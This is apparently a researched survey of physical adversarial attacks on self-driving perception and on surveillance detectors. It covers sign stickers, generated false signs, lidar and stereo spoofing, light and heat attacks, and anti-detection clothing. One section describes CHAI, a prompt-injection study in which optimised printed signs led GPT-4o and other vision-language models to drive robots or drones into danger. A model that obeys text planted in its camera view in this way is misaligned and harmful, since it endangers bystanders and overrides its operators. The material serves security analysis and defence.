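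The tests at 5 mph may also have been unusually hard for the attacker because, under the formula, a slower car gets more chances to detect the sign. If the sign is detectable from 30 metres and takes one second to memorise, a car has about 13 chances at 5 mph and fewer than three at 25 mph. A hiding attack that works 90% of the time at each chance would succeed in about 24% of encounters at 5 mph and 75% at 25 mph. The 6.67% measured on the parking roof could therefore be too low for ordinary roads, at least for cars with this kind of memory.

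The group printed the three hiding attacks on stop signs, filmed them outdoors from up to 30 metres away and calculated both kinds of rate for speeds of 25 to 35 mph. It did this for the models the attacks target and six other detectors.

| Hiding attack | Target model, per frame | Target model, per encounter | Six other detectors, per frame | Six other detectors, per encounter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
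| Eykholt and colleagues | 56.8% | 6.6% | 42.6% | 14.5% |
| Zhao and colleagues | 87.1% | 45.1% | 38.9% | 12.4% |
| Jia and colleagues | 47.5% | 5.2% | 35.7% | 11.0% |

The part of the approach where the attack works least well lowers these scores the most. The attack from Eykholt's group hid the sign in every frame beyond 25 metres, but in only 10% of frames between 10 and 5 metres.

That exposes a problem with using the measure for stop signs. SysHA counts the attack as failed if the car detects the sign at any point before passing it, even if that is too late to stop. In the group's earlier simulation, a car at 30 mph needed about 15 metres to brake. The same attack hid the sign in 65% of frames between 20 and 15 metres away, and in practically all frames farther out. If the car gets one chance to detect the sign in each five-metre stretch, the sign stays hidden up to the braking point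 in about 65% of encounters, but all the way to the sign in fewer than 1%. Much of the fall from 56.8% to 6.6% therefore comes from detections that would be too late for the car to stop. SysHA fairly measures what the dashboard shows, but it can make a hiding attack look less dangerous than it is.

Appearing attacks, by contrast, look more effective when counted per encounter than per frame. Zhao and colleagues had published one attack of each kind. Per frame, their hiding attack was about three times as effective on the target model as their appearing attack. Per encounter, the appearing attack succeeded 87.6% of the time and the hiding attack 45.1%. On the six other detectors, the figures were 64.2% and 12.4%. When one detection is enough, a crude pattern also does nearly as well as a sophisticated one. Zhao's group had developed a refinement to make false signs work over a wider range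 of distances. Adding it to the attack from Eykholt's group raised success from under 70% of frames to over 80%, but only from 98.2% to 100% of encounters.

The McAfee tape fits neither measure, because it changed one sign into another. If such an attack works during only part of the approach, the result depends on whether the car keeps its first reading or replaces it with a later one. Wang and colleagues left that question to future work and did not test appearing attacks on their four cars.

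### False signs on production cars

Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025), a team that includes two of the same researchers, have since run that test in *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*. They used an image generator to produce pictures that a detector identifies as a road sign but most people do not. The generator starts from a description of a sign with some features changed, such as a ghost instead of the word "STOP". The software then adjusts the picture step by step to raise the detector's score for the sign, while a second model checks that the picture still matches the changed part of the description. An attacker could display the result on a billboard, a T-shirt or the back of a van. Ma and colleagues argue that this also avoids tampering with a real sign, which may be illegal.

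The team printed the pictures as posters 60 cm square and filmed them from up to 30 metres away, at several angles and in three kinds of light. The attack succeeded in 83.3% of frames overall. The false 5 km/h limit worked in more than 96% of frames even at night. The false stop sign worked in 85.4% of frames in sunshine and 47.8% at night. In sunshine, six detectors that the team had not used in the design also reported a stop sign in 64% to 100% of frames.

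The team tested two production models from leading brands, which it does not name. It placed the posters in front of the car or off to one side and drove past ten times in each arrangement, on a sunny afternoon. Between runs it moved the car away to clear its memory. The cars displayed a false 5 km/h limit or a false "children crossing" sign in 97% of the runs.

That result differs greatly from the 6.67% for hiding attacks, in the direction that sign memory predicts. But the cars and signs were also different, and the attack was newer and much stronger per frame. In sunshine, the false speed limit worked in 97.7% of frames, which left little for memory to add. Ma and colleagues did not try an older appearing attack on the same two cars, so their result can't separate the effect of memory from that of a better design. It does show that an attacker without access to a car's software can reliably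 make a false sign appear on its dashboard.

A false reading on the dashboard does not by itself show that a car would make a dangerous manoeuvre. An observer in the back seat recorded what the cars displayed, and the team does not report that either car slowed down. It tested braking only in simulation, where the false stop sign made a car stop in all ten runs and earlier attacks did so in none. The simulated car detected the older patterns only at short range, too late to affect its decision. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) argues for tests on physical vehicles that act on what they detect, because an attack that often fools a detector may not affect how the car drives.

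Ma and colleagues also asked 121 people about the pictures. About 21% thought they saw a real sign of the relevant type, compared with 90% for a genuine sign, and 41% thought the picture was likely to appear in daily life. The disguise is therefore far from perfect, but it is the method's main advantage over putting up a convincing copy of a real sign, which could also make a car read a false speed limit. A driver would see the copy too and might obey or report it, but may have no idea why the car reacted to a generated picture.

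### Alterations that people overlook

Other researchers have recently tried to make changes to real signs less conspicuous. Kühr, Yildirim and colleagues (2026), in *The Spectrum Strikes Back*, fooled sign classifiers with near-infrared light, which people cannot see. Written instructions on a sign might also mislead a vehicle steered by a vision-language model. Two recent studies of printed patches, a simpler approach, indicate how much that method has advanced, though neither involved a production car.

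Ji, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *The Outline of Deception*, confined the pattern to a narrow band around the edge of the sign and matched its colours and texture to the background. The number or symbol in the middle, where drivers look, stays uncovered. In altered image files, the pattern fooled four classifiers 80% to 92% of the time. They then printed altered signs on A4 paper and photographed them with a phone from 0.5 to 1.5 metres away. The classifier they had designed the pattern to fool was wrong on 78.3% of the photographs, and three others were wrong on 43% to 52%.

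The printed signs were small, so these distances are equivalent to longer ones for full-size signs. A sign as wide as an A4 page looks as large from 1.5 metres as a standard American stop sign does from about 5.4 metres. But a car needs to read most signs from farther away than that, and the success rate fell as the distance grew. The researchers also cropped the photographs before classification, so the test, like the 2017 sticker experiment, does not show whether a detector would be fooled.

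In *Physical Evaluation of Naturalistic Adversarial Patches for Camera-Based Traffic-Sign Detection* (2026), D'Urso, Sakib and colleagues tested a detector running on a small research vehicle that stood still in front of a stop sign. Their patches came from an image generator that started from pictures of a peacock, a dog and a bear. At 0.3 metres, the largest patches lowered the detector's score for "stop" from 0.78 to between 0.42 and 0.46, which would hide the sign only if the detector's threshold for reporting a sign were higher than that. At 0.9 metres, they lowered the score by about 0.01 at most.

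The researchers also tested plain black and white squares of the same sizes, a comparison that many studies of this kind leave out. At 0.3 metres, the large squares lowered the score by 0.23 and 0.27, while the designed patches lowered it by 0.32 to 0.36. At 0.6 metres, the black square had a larger effect than any of the designed patches. Part of the patches' effect may therefore come from covering some of the sign.

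The same doubt applies to the two combinations that hid a stop sign from a production car. Wang and colleagues tested clean signs and signs with designed patterns, but none with plain stickers of the same size. Their results therefore can't show whether that car misses a stop sign only when the pattern is carefully designed, or would also miss one with an ordinary sticker.

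## Do more sensors or a language model make a vehicle harder to fool?

Extra sensors make it harder to hide a solid obstacle from a vehicle or to make the vehicle detect one that isn't there. They help much less against a false road sign, because the camera is usually the only sensor that can read it. A vision-language model may help a vehicle cope with unusual scenes, but it also gives attackers a new method, since the model may follow instructions written on a board.

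### Why several sensors should help

Cameras, lidar and radar measure different things. A camera records colour and brightness, so it can capture text and traffic lights, but it works poorly in the dark. Lidar sends out laser pulses and times their return to measure distance, building a precise three-dimensional cloud of points. Radar uses radio waves and also measures speed. It works well in fog and rain, but its picture is coarse. A printed pattern that fools a camera does not change how long a laser pulse takes to return. To make a car with all three sensors report a false obstacle, an attacker generally has to produce matching evidence in several of them at the same place and time.

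How much extra sensors help depends on the rule for combining them. As an invented example, suppose each sensor is normally wrong about an obstacle 10% of the time, independently of the others, and an attacker can fool the camera every time but can't affect the radar or lidar.

| The car acts on an obstacle if | Attack with a false obstacle succeeds | Attack that hides a real obstacle succeeds |
|---|---|---|
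| Any one sensor reports it | 100% | 1% |
| At least two sensors report it | 19% | 19% |
| All three sensors report it | 1% | 100% |

The majority rule in the middle row protects against both kinds of attack, though not perfectly. A maker that worries most about running someone over might prefer the first rule, but then fooling a single sensor is enough to make the car brake for nothing. Real sensors also don't fail independently, since heavy fog can weaken a camera and a lidar at the same time.

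Real cars rarely combine their sensors by such a simple vote. *SoK*, a review of attacks on vehicle sensors (Khan, Islam and Hasan, 2026), describes two main designs. In early fusion, software merges the raw or lightly processed data, for example by projecting the lidar points onto the camera image, and one model detects objects in the combined data. In late fusion, each sensor has its own detector, which draws boxes around objects, and the software then matches the boxes from different sensors. To match a camera box with a lidar box, it projects the lidar box onto the image and divides the area the two boxes share by the total area they cover. If both boxes are 100 pixels square and one lies 20 pixels to the side of the other, they share 8,000 square pixels and cover 12,000, which gives 0.67. With a threshold of 0.5, the software would treat them as one object.

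Mobileye, which supplied the camera that misread the taped speed limit sign in McAfee's test, offers two defenses against attacks on signs. One is for an automated car to rely on what most of its sensors (camera, radar and lidar) agree on. The other is a shared map that records how other cars treated the same sign.

The majority rule works for obstacles but helps little with speed limits. A lidar can confirm that a flat board stands beside the road, but neither it nor the radar can normally tell whether the number is 35 or 85. *Lights, Camera, Attack* (Domeke, Kühr and colleagues, 2026) lists sign content, lane markings and the state of traffic lights among the things for which cars still depend on cameras. The other sensors may even make a false sign more credible, because there is a real board where the camera reports one.

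The map is a better check on long-standing signs than on new or temporary ones. If thousands of cars have passed a place at 35 mph, there is good reason to doubt a sudden reading of 85. A new sign or a temporary one at roadworks has no such history, and temporary signs often contradict the map legitimately. Gupta and Passerone list the lack of up-to-date detailed maps among the reasons automated cars have trouble with sudden events on the road. A false sign that stayed up for weeks might also get into the map, although drivers who ignored it would leave evidence against it.

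Some evidence suggests that combining sensors makes a vehicle harder to fool about obstacles. In tests using simulators and recorded sensor data, *What Would Trojans Do?* (2023) found that attacks on the camera alone had limited effect on vehicles with several sensors. It also concluded that lidar was critical, so an attacker who could corrupt the lidar's data posed a more serious threat.

### False points at the wrong distance

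Attackers can make a lidar detect objects that are not there by firing laser pulses at it, which the sensor records as reflections. Other methods are cheaper and need no laser, such as the mirrors that Yahia, Alla and colleagues (2025) used in *Seeing is Deceiving*. A lidar's software calculates positions as if each pulse travelled in a straight line, so when a mirror diverts a pulse to another object, the software places that object behind the mirror. If the diverted pulse never returns, the mirror itself can be missing from the data.

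In *Invisible but Detected*, Kobayashi, Nomoto and colleagues used shadows instead. A solid object blocks the laser, which leaves a gap in the points behind it, and detectors can learn to treat such gaps as a sign of an object. The researchers created false shadows at distances of 1 to 14 metres.

Adding a camera defeats the simplest of these attacks. Hallyburton, Liu and colleagues (2021) found that ordinary lidar spoofing could not disrupt systems that combined a lidar with a camera. An attacker could add false lidar points to an empty stretch of road, but the camera image showed nothing there.

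The group then designed an attack that keeps the camera and lidar consistent. A camera box shows an object's direction but not directly its distance. Everything that could appear inside the box lies within a pyramid that widens outward from the camera, and engineers call the part in front of the car a frustum. The attacker places false lidar points inside a real vehicle's frustum, but nearer or farther than the vehicle. Both sensors then detect a car in the same direction, so a check that compares directions finds nothing wrong.

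The matching rule for boxes does limit how far the attacker can move the object. A car twice as far away looks half as wide and half as tall, so its box covers only a quarter of the area. If the boxes share a centre, a car at distance $Z$ and a false one at a greater distance $Z'$ have an overlap of

$$\text{overlap} = \left(\frac{Z}{Z'}\right)^2$$

With a threshold of 0.5, the false distance can be up to about 1.4 times the true one. A car 20 metres ahead could appear to be 28 metres away or, by the same reasoning, 14. This is simplified, but an eight-metre error is enough to affect whether a car brakes. A design that accepts any cluster of lidar points within the frustum of the camera's box would set no such limit.

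According to Duke University's *Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion for Autonomous Vehicles*, the attack compromised six designs, three that used only lidar and three that combined it with a camera. It also got past three defences that other researchers had built against lidar spoofing. The tests covered perception algorithms, not production cars.

Khan and colleagues cite an experiment in which single objects interfered with camera, lidar and radar at the same time, bypassing the protection that redundant sensors are meant to provide. In their own digital simulation, a false image from an infrared laser and false lidar points combined into one obstacle. The simulation assumed that an attacker could line up both signals on a moving car, which is the hardest part of the attack.

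The evidence on sensor fusion is thin. Khan and colleagues reviewed 48 studies of attacks on vehicle perception from 2019 to 2025, and only seven targeted systems that fuse several sensors. Sixteen proposed fusion as a defence, often without testing whether it would stop the attack they described. The review also found that attacks on lidar and radar mostly assumed a white-box attacker, while black-box attacks were largely confined to cameras. It is fair to say that fusion makes an attack harder, but nobody has measured by how much on the cars people ride in.

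### Patterns that distort distance

Some vehicles and robots measure distance with two cameras side by side instead of a lidar. A nearby object appears in noticeably different positions in the two images, and a distant one in almost the same position. Software finds the same point in both images and calculates its distance:

$$Z = \frac{fB}{d}$$

- $Z$ is the distance to the point.
- $f$ is the focal length of the cameras, measured in pixels.
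- $B$ is the gap between the two cameras.
- $d$ is the difference between the point's positions in the two images, also in pixels.

With a focal length of 1,000 pixels and cameras 0.3 metres apart, a point 20 metres away shifts by 15 pixels between the two images. The software must match the point correctly in both images to calculate its distance. If the surface has stripes that repeat every five pixels in the image, a shift of 10 or 20 pixels matches as well as one of 15, and the software could place the surface at 30 metres or at 15.

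University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026) describes tests of this weakness by a team led by Sara Rampazzi, with two universities in Japan. The team tried several sensors, conventional algorithms and AI models, and found the same problem in all of them. In a driving test using a real vehicle at the university's test site, the team projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle. The perception system placed part of the vehicle closer than it was, by enough to trigger a response such as braking. The announcement gives no success rates and names no production car that failed.

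Rampazzi stresses that the problem can occur without an attacker, because a fence with regular slats can have the same effect. Carmakers would have a reason to fix it even if nobody abused it.

Other research indicates that a crude pattern is not always enough. *DepthVanish* (2025) put a plain repeating pattern on a patch seven metres away, and the model still estimated the distance at 7.1 metres. Earlier digital attacks had covered the whole image with repeating noise. A patch leaves its surroundings unchanged, which presumably helps the model find the right match. *DepthVanish* therefore had to optimise the pattern's structure. The University of Florida team also reports that a small pattern can work if it is in the right place. The attack looks easier in one study than in the other, but both rely on the same underlying weakness.

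*Pixel-Optimization-Free Patch Attack on Stereo Depth Estimation* (2025) tested its patches outdoors, using two industrial cameras mounted on an unmanned ground vehicle at about the height and spacing of cameras on a real car. The vehicle drove towards the patches until they were two metres away. Zhao, Huai and colleagues (2026) aimed for a different effect in *Cheating Stereo Matching in Full-Scale*, designing a texture that makes an object blend into its surroundings in the depth estimate so that the software would not recognise it as a separate obstacle.

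An attacker who can touch the car may not need a pattern. In *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth* (2026), researchers scratched one lens of a commercial stereo camera and left the other clean. Where bright light streaked across the scratched lens, the camera reported a continuous surface about two metres ahead, although the real surface was 21 metres away. The clean lens's view did not correct the error, because the calculation requires both views to be right.

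*Hacking self-driving cars by applying patches* (Laskov, 2026) describes a related attack in which researchers in Munich stuck tape over a camera or a lidar. Both sensors are on the outside of the car, and few owners check them for tape. But someone who can tape over a sensor could also cover it with mud, so the important question is whether the car detects that anything is wrong.

A separate lidar or radar would contradict many of these false distances. But if one sensor reports a surface at two metres and another reports open road up to 21 metres, the cautious choice is to brake, which may be all the attacker wants. So a false obstacle is harder to rule out than a falsely clear road, unless the car has good reason to distrust one of its sensors.

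### Light that spoils the picture

Cameras have other weaknesses that come from how they form a picture. Many read the image one row at a time, so a light that flickers too fast for people to notice can colour some rows differently from others. In *Invisible Adversarial Stripes on Traffic Sign*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025) used flickering LEDs to add stripes to the camera's image of a sign, which misled the car's sign reading but were invisible to people.

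Domeke and colleagues attacked a different step, called high dynamic range. To capture both bright and dark areas, a camera takes several exposures of different lengths in quick succession and merges them. The merging software relies on the lighting staying the same between exposures. A pulsing lamp's flashes fall on some exposures more than others, so the merged picture can come out too bright, too dark or partly washed out. The attacker can do this by aiming the lamp at the camera, without access to its software.

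The researchers tested eight cameras, including phones, security cameras and one made for cars. To separate the effect of the attack's light pulses from ordinary glare, they compared the pulses with steady light and random flashing. In one comparison, the picture's median brightness was 11.2 with no lamp. Steady light raised it to 68.2 and random flashing to 81.5, while the attack lowered it to 9.0. The attack made 50% of frames from an iPhone 16 Pro extremely dark compared with steady light, and 33.7% of frames from a Wyze security camera. The Wyze camera also switched on its own spotlight or night vision in all ten attacks, but in none of the trials with steady or random light.

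Not every camera went dark, and high dynamic range doesn't explain all of the effect. A camera without it still darkened severely in 27% to 30% of frames, though rarely to the same extreme. The conditions also favoured the attacker. On the iPhone, the change in brightness fell by about four fifths when the researchers moved the lamp from two metres away to eight, and it shrank to about a tenth when they turned on dim lighting.

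The car test used a comma 3X, a device drivers can buy to add driver assistance to an ordinary car. The car stayed parked, with the lamp three metres in front of the camera. The part of the image showing a traffic cone became severely dark in 23% of frames, but the parts showing a pedestrian and a speed limit sign became brighter. The device normally displayed a green path on an open road and a red one when an object blocked the way, but during the attack it displayed neither. This is a fault in a real product, but Domeke and colleagues do not claim the car would have failed to brake, because they could not observe what the software had detected or planned.

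The attack was not tested on a car with lidar or radar. It would not affect those sensors, which might still detect a pedestrian. However, a damaged camera image is still a valid file, so the software may weight it as heavily as an undamaged one if nothing signals a fault.

### Heat, and a case where fusion backfires

Thermal cameras record heat instead of visible light, which helps a car detect people at night or in fog. Companies including Zoox and Nuro have put them on automated vehicles, according to *The Heat is On* (Bhupathiraju, Xie and colleagues, 2026). The group showed that a heat lamp, which passers-by would hardly notice, can make these cameras miss a pedestrian or detect one who isn't there.

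A thermal camera measures thousands of levels of heat but usually outputs only 256 shades of grey, so its software must divide those shades among the temperatures in view. A simple method spreads them evenly. If everything in the scene is between 20 and 40 °C, a pedestrian at 34 °C differs from a wall at 26 °C by about 100 shades. If someone adds an object at 120 °C, the shades have to cover a range five times as wide, and the difference shrinks to about 20 shades. Manufacturers use more flexible methods to prevent this, but Bhupathiraju and colleagues found that these methods begin to behave like the simple one when temperatures in the scene vary widely.

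The group tested three thermal cameras with three detectors trained on thermal images. At night, with no lamp, the detectors found a pedestrian crossing the road at least 96% of the time. With the lamp on, they missed the pedestrian in every image from two of the cameras. With the third camera, one detector still found the pedestrian in up to 46% of images. For one of the other two cameras, the researchers had first changed a setting to imitate a scene with widely varying temperatures, so its 100% miss rate applies to an unfavourable scene, not an average night.

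They then mounted the cameras on a car and drove at 40 km/h towards a pedestrian standing beside the lamp. The detectors missed the pedestrian in 93% to 100% of cases with the first two cameras and in 43% to 78% with the third.

A second attack exploits the way thermal cameras recalibrate themselves every few minutes. If a person-shaped heat source is close to the camera during recalibration, the correction leaves a faint outline of it in later images, even after the source is gone. On the moving car, the detectors reported a false pedestrian in at least 92%, 84% and 55% of images from the three cameras. An attacker would have to keep the source within a few metres of the camera for a while, for example at a traffic light.

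Two models that combine thermal images with ordinary camera images still lost accuracy under attack, even though the lamp does not affect the ordinary images. The researchers tested the models by adding simulated heat effects to recorded thermal images and leaving the matching ordinary ones unchanged. Before the attack, both models scored at least 0.94 out of 1 for accuracy on pedestrians. The score fell by 0.80 for the model that merges the two images pixel by pixel, but by only 0.31 for the one that analyses each image first and then chooses which features to use.

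Outlines left by calibration made the two fusion models detect false pedestrians in up to 56% and 70% of images, compared with more than 90% for detectors that used thermal images alone. But reflections inside the lens did so in up to 98% and 91% of images. The model that chooses its features did worst against reflections because it gives priority to the thermal image, on the assumption that the ordinary one adds little in poor light. A strong false signal in the thermal image therefore overrides a correct ordinary image.

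*Can Autonomous Vehicles Keep Their Cool?* (2026), a survey of attacks that use heat, treats this as a general danger. It makes sense to give the thermal camera more weight at night or in glare, but if the software accepts thermal evidence alone, one false heat source can dominate the combined result. Lidar and radar, both of which Bhupathiraju and colleagues discuss, could provide a check. But in fog and rain, when a car most needs its thermal camera, lidar loses range and accuracy, and radar is too coarse for fine detail.

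The group tested research detectors rather than a complete driving system, so it is unclear whether any car on sale would miss a pedestrian in this way. The experiment shows that a second sensor helps only if the software weighs its data sensibly, and that an attacker can choose the conditions in which the weighting is worst.

### Instructions written on a sign

All of these attacks give the software false evidence about what is around the vehicle. A vision-language model may instead describe the scene correctly and then do something dangerous because it follows instructions on a sign. This happens because its operator instructs it in text and it can also read text in the camera image, with no firm boundary between the two. Security researchers use the term "prompt injection" for slipping instructions into material that a model is supposed to analyse.

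*CHAI* (Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) tested whether signs could mislead a vehicle's language model. Holding up a sign often fails. In one example, a car had stopped for pedestrians, and the model rightly ignored a sign that told it to proceed. When the researchers changed only the sign's colours, the model issued a command to go.

Their method finds effective signs in two stages. First, a language model proposes short commands, the researchers' software inserts them into pictures of the scene, and the results guide the next proposals. Second, a search program tries the promising phrases in different colours and keeps the combinations that work across many pictures. The attack is black-box, but the attacker must be able to query the same model and is assumed to know the instructions the operator gave it.

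The researchers tested the method on three tasks. In the first, a drone has to choose a safe roof for an emergency landing, and the attacker wants it to pick a crowded one. In the second, a research system called DriveLM uses pictures from six cameras to decide what a car should do. In the third, CloudTrack, a tracking system for drones, has to find a particular police car, and the attacker wants it to follow a different one. The researchers used two models, OpenAI's GPT-4o and the freely downloadable InternVL2.5.

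They also ran a physical test with a small robotic vehicle. Another robot blocked its way, so the correct action was to stop. The attacker placed a printed sign on or beside that robot. The table gives the share of images in which the model chose the action the attacker wanted. For the first three tasks, the search had not used these images.

| Task | GPT-4o, no sign | GPT-4o, with sign | InternVL2.5, no sign | InternVL2.5, with sign |
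|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone landing | 0% | 71.4% | 21.9% | 52.2% |
| Driving | 2.1% | 81.9% | 33.1% | 51.3% |
| Tracking a police car | 0% | 91.0% | 15.0% | 66.5% |
| Real robot, sign on the obstacle | 4.3% | 87.8% | 17.4% | 54.3% |
| Real robot, sign beside it | 4.3% | 92.5% | 17.4% | 42.1% |

The columns without a sign show that InternVL2.5 often made the wrong choice on its own. In the driving task, the sign raised its rate of wrong actions by only 18 percentage points, compared with 80 for GPT-4o. Burbano and colleagues think GPT-4o was easier to mislead because it reads text better. If so, improving a model's reading could make it easier to mislead, unless its developers also teach it which text to ignore. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and the tests do not show how newer models would respond.

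The choice of words mattered more than the colours. In a variant of the driving test, GPT-4o took the wrong action 58% of the time when the researchers optimised the colours but not the phrase, 66% with good phrases in plain colours, and 84% with both. Signs in Chinese, Spanish and a mixture of Spanish and English also worked in examples, so bystanders may not understand what a sign says.

Most of these figures are per image, but the researchers also simulated the full landing, with the drone taking new pictures as it flew. Without a sign, it always landed on the safe roof. With a sign on the dangerous roof, it landed there in 92% of runs. The attack success rate thus stayed high when counted per encounter, unlike that of most sticker attacks on stop signs. A sign with large, readable letters does not depend on fine details that blur with distance.

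In its explanations during the robot test, GPT-4o identified the other robot and wrote that moving forward could cause a collision, but it still told the vehicle to proceed because the sign suggested that it was safe. The model already had the evidence it needed and gave the sign more weight, so a better detector would not have prevented the error. Neither would a lidar whose data went to the same model as one more piece of evidence.

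A separate system able to block the model's commands could have prevented the collision. The small robot followed those commands and had one camera at the front. A car whose radar or lidar can trigger the brakes independently would probably have stopped before the obstacle, regardless of how the sign affected the model's output.

### How much authority do such models have in real cars?

The Drive's *Research Shows How Self-Driving AI Can Be Hijacked* (2026) described the attack as not necessarily a danger to existing autonomous vehicles yet. The danger depends on how much control their makers give to a language model. Waymo, which operates driverless taxis in several American cities, said in December 2025 that its driving software includes a vision-language model trained with the help of Google's Gemini. The model interprets rare and complicated scenes, such as a burning vehicle on the road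 ahead. A faster part of the software processes camera, lidar and radar data. Both parts contribute to the planned path, and a separate layer checks the path before the car follows it.

The most important difference between this design and the robot in CHAI is that the language model cannot drive the car into an obstacle on its own. Such a check is good at catching collisions, but it is less clear that it would catch a needless stop, a detour or a wrong turn, because a path free of obstacles may still be the one an attacker wanted.

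The model can't ignore all text, because cars have to respond to people who direct traffic with handheld signs at roadworks or after an accident. Burbano and colleagues note that automated vehicles already struggle with this. A car also can't check whether someone is authorised to direct traffic, since it has no list of everyone who might legitimately hold up a sign. The researchers conclude that the vehicle has to judge whether an instruction suits its surroundings and task. For example, it is usually safe for a car to stop at a stranger's sign, but dangerous to follow one directing it through a crossing full of people.

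## Can people and vehicles hide from automated surveillance?

Printed patterns can hide a person from some detection software, and in August 2026 a car covered in one apparently evaded a plate-reading camera. Nobody has shown that either method works reliably against the systems police use.

People and vehicles that evade automated detection usually still appear in the footage, where anyone who watches it will see them. But because the software doesn't detect them, the system raises no alert and adds no entry to the index that police search later. Cameras record far more video than people can watch, so someone missing from the index may be hard to find.

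### One camera, several programs

A surveillance system may run several programs on the same picture, and a pattern that defeats one of them may not affect the others. A person detector draws a box around anyone in view. Face recognition software finds a face, converts it into a list of perhaps a few hundred numbers, and reports a match if that list is similar enough to a known person's. According to DeFlock The USA's *Can a Shirt Really Confuse a Flock Camera?* (2026), a plate reader looks for a high-contrast rectangle that could be a licence plate and then reads the characters on it.

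Flock Safety sells plate-reading cameras to American police forces and private customers. Besides reading plates, its software can identify a car's make, model, colour, body style, damage, roof racks and decals, according to Carscoops' *A Hacker Wrapped A Toyota And Flock's Cameras Couldn't Tell* (2026). Police have also used Flock's network to look for people. Schneier on Security's *On Flock License Plate Tracking Cameras* (2026) quotes searches such as "person on skateboard" and says some mentioned race or signs of political affiliation.

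For the Mozilla Foundation's *Antisurveillance Fashion Privacy Review*, a reviewer walked past a consumer security camera that sends a phone alert when it detects a human. Patterned products from two makers prevented the alert, but a pair of anti-recognition glasses did not. The glasses may still work against face recognition, which is a different program from the person detection that triggers the alert.

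A shirt that hides its wearer from a person detector also prevents a face match if the system looks for faces only inside the boxes the detector draws around people. The shirt doesn't protect the wearer's identity if the system searches the whole picture for faces.

### From a cardboard square to a T-shirt

Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé, of KU Leuven in Belgium, published the best-known early attack on a person detector in *Fooling automated surveillance cameras* (2019). They designed a colourful, printable patch to fool YOLOv2, a fast and freely available detector. People could hang the patch around their necks, according to Tangermann's *This colourful picture is like an invisibility cloak for AI* (2019). When the researchers added the patch to photographs digitally, the detector found only about a quarter of the people it had found without the patch. With a patch of random noise, it still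 found about 87%, so most of the effect came from the design rather than from covering part of the body.

A stiff card facing the camera is an easier case than cloth, which wrinkles as the wearer moves. The wrinkles distort the pattern in ways that a simulation of viewing angles and lighting does not cover. Later in 2019, a team from Northeastern University, MIT and IBM added wrinkles to the simulation. They used a thin plate spline, a formula that bends a flat picture smoothly so that chosen points land where they would lie on a creased shirt. They then searched for a pattern that worked on average across many creases. Daily Dot reports success rates of 79% in digital tests and 63% with a real shirt. The real-shirt figure comes from ten videos, according to Quartz's *Anti-surveillance t-shirts don't fool security cameras*. A later version of the study put the real-shirt rate at 57% of frames,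 compared with 18% for the best earlier method.

As with road signs, the success rate per frame can overstate the chance of staying hidden for a whole encounter, because one detection may be enough to trigger an alert. If a shirt works 63% of the time and the system checks for people at ten independent moments during a walk, the wearer would escape detection on only about 1% of walks. A system that avoids false alarms by waiting for several detections in a row would be easier to hide from.

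The pattern also becomes less effective with distance. In a picture 1,920 pixels wide with a 90-degree field of view, a shirt front half a metre across spans about 96 pixels at 5 metres and fewer than 10 at 50 metres. Fine detail is lost at that distance, although the detector may also struggle to find the person.

Quaranta (2025) found that published patches designed for older detectors had limited effect on newer models, and then designed new patches with full knowledge of the target. Attacks on detectors also tend to transfer poorly to transformer-based models. Patches did suppress detections in one such model in the experiment described earlier, but the attacker there could query the model and adjust the patch. Newer detectors are still vulnerable, but a vendor can use a software update to replace the detector that a printed shirt was designed to fool.

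### What the clothing makers promise

Some labels sell these patterns as protection from face recognition. In The Record's *Facial recognition's latest foe*, Rachele Didero, founder of the Italian label Cap_able, said her knitwear fooled YOLO about 60% of the time, meaning that the software identified, for example, a giraffe instead of a human face. But the standard versions of YOLO have a label for people and none for faces, so the figure probably measures person detection. NtechLab, which sells face recognition, says its technology works despite such patterns, according to Biometric Update's *Designers take on facial recognition with adversarial fashion*. Both companies could be right, since they may be describing different programs.

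Some weaknesses in face recognition can be exploited without a special pattern. The University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Keep the beard* describes tests of four open-source and two commercial systems on pairs of face images that differ in a chosen attribute, such as a hat or make-up. Amazon's system could recognise people in sunglasses unless they were East Asian, and most of the others did worse. In *Design-driven Deception of Face Recognition*, Petrelli, Dulake and colleagues (2026) tested physical disguises in real life and concluded that altering image files works well as an attack but does not capture the complexity of live face recognition.

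In 404 Media's *This 'Digital Camouflage' Shirt Confuses AI-Powered Surveillance Cameras*, a reporter held up a shirt by the artist Simon Weckert, and the green box marked "PERSON" disappeared from a screen. It came back when the reporter took the shirt away. Weckert made the shirt in response to new police cameras at a Berlin underground station, but the demonstration did not use one of them.

Few studies carefully test ways to hide from automated surveillance. VentureBeat's *Study finds that few researchers thoroughly test adversarial attacks on surveillance AI* (2020) describes a research review, which found that studies of clothing meant to fool cameras rarely varied the wearer's height, weight or way of wearing the garment. Some researchers did not test their methods thoroughly in real life, or described their tests in too little detail for others to repeat.

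### Thirty-one million tests

Bill Swearingen, a security professional in Kansas City, has searched for such patterns on a much larger scale. TechSpot's *A cybersecurity researcher covered a Toyota in an AI-generated pattern* (2026) reports that his project, noRecognition, uses a model that learns by testing each pattern against detection software and adjusting it if the software still finds the target. After about 31 million tests, Swearingen said, it had produced patterns that could defeat all 11 open-source models he had tried.

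Those tests were digital, and no single pattern has beaten all 11 models. Swearingen told Fast Company Middle East (*AI security cameras are everywhere. Can these garments scramble them all?*, 2026) that he had beaten each model individually and was now looking for one pattern that works on many at once. Someone walking past cameras of several makes would need such a pattern.

The 11 models also may not closely match the products that police use. TechSpot wrote that they include software used in systems "associated with" Flock's plate readers, Axon's body cameras and the face recognition company Clearview AI. Cluley's *An "invisible" car?* (2026) went further and called it the software behind those products. But hamradio.my's *DarkCogswell* (2026), a hobbyist's summary of the project's research, lists five person detectors, four face detectors and two face recognition models. It lists no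 plate reader or dedicated vehicle detector, though some of the general designs can also detect cars.

The project's most realistic target is a person detector it extracted from a commercial surveillance camera. In simulation, garments covered in the pattern hid the wearer from this detector in 148 of 240 trials (61.7%). The project also tests a solid black garment of the same size and credits the pattern only with the difference between the two rates. The 61.7% is the rate before that subtraction.

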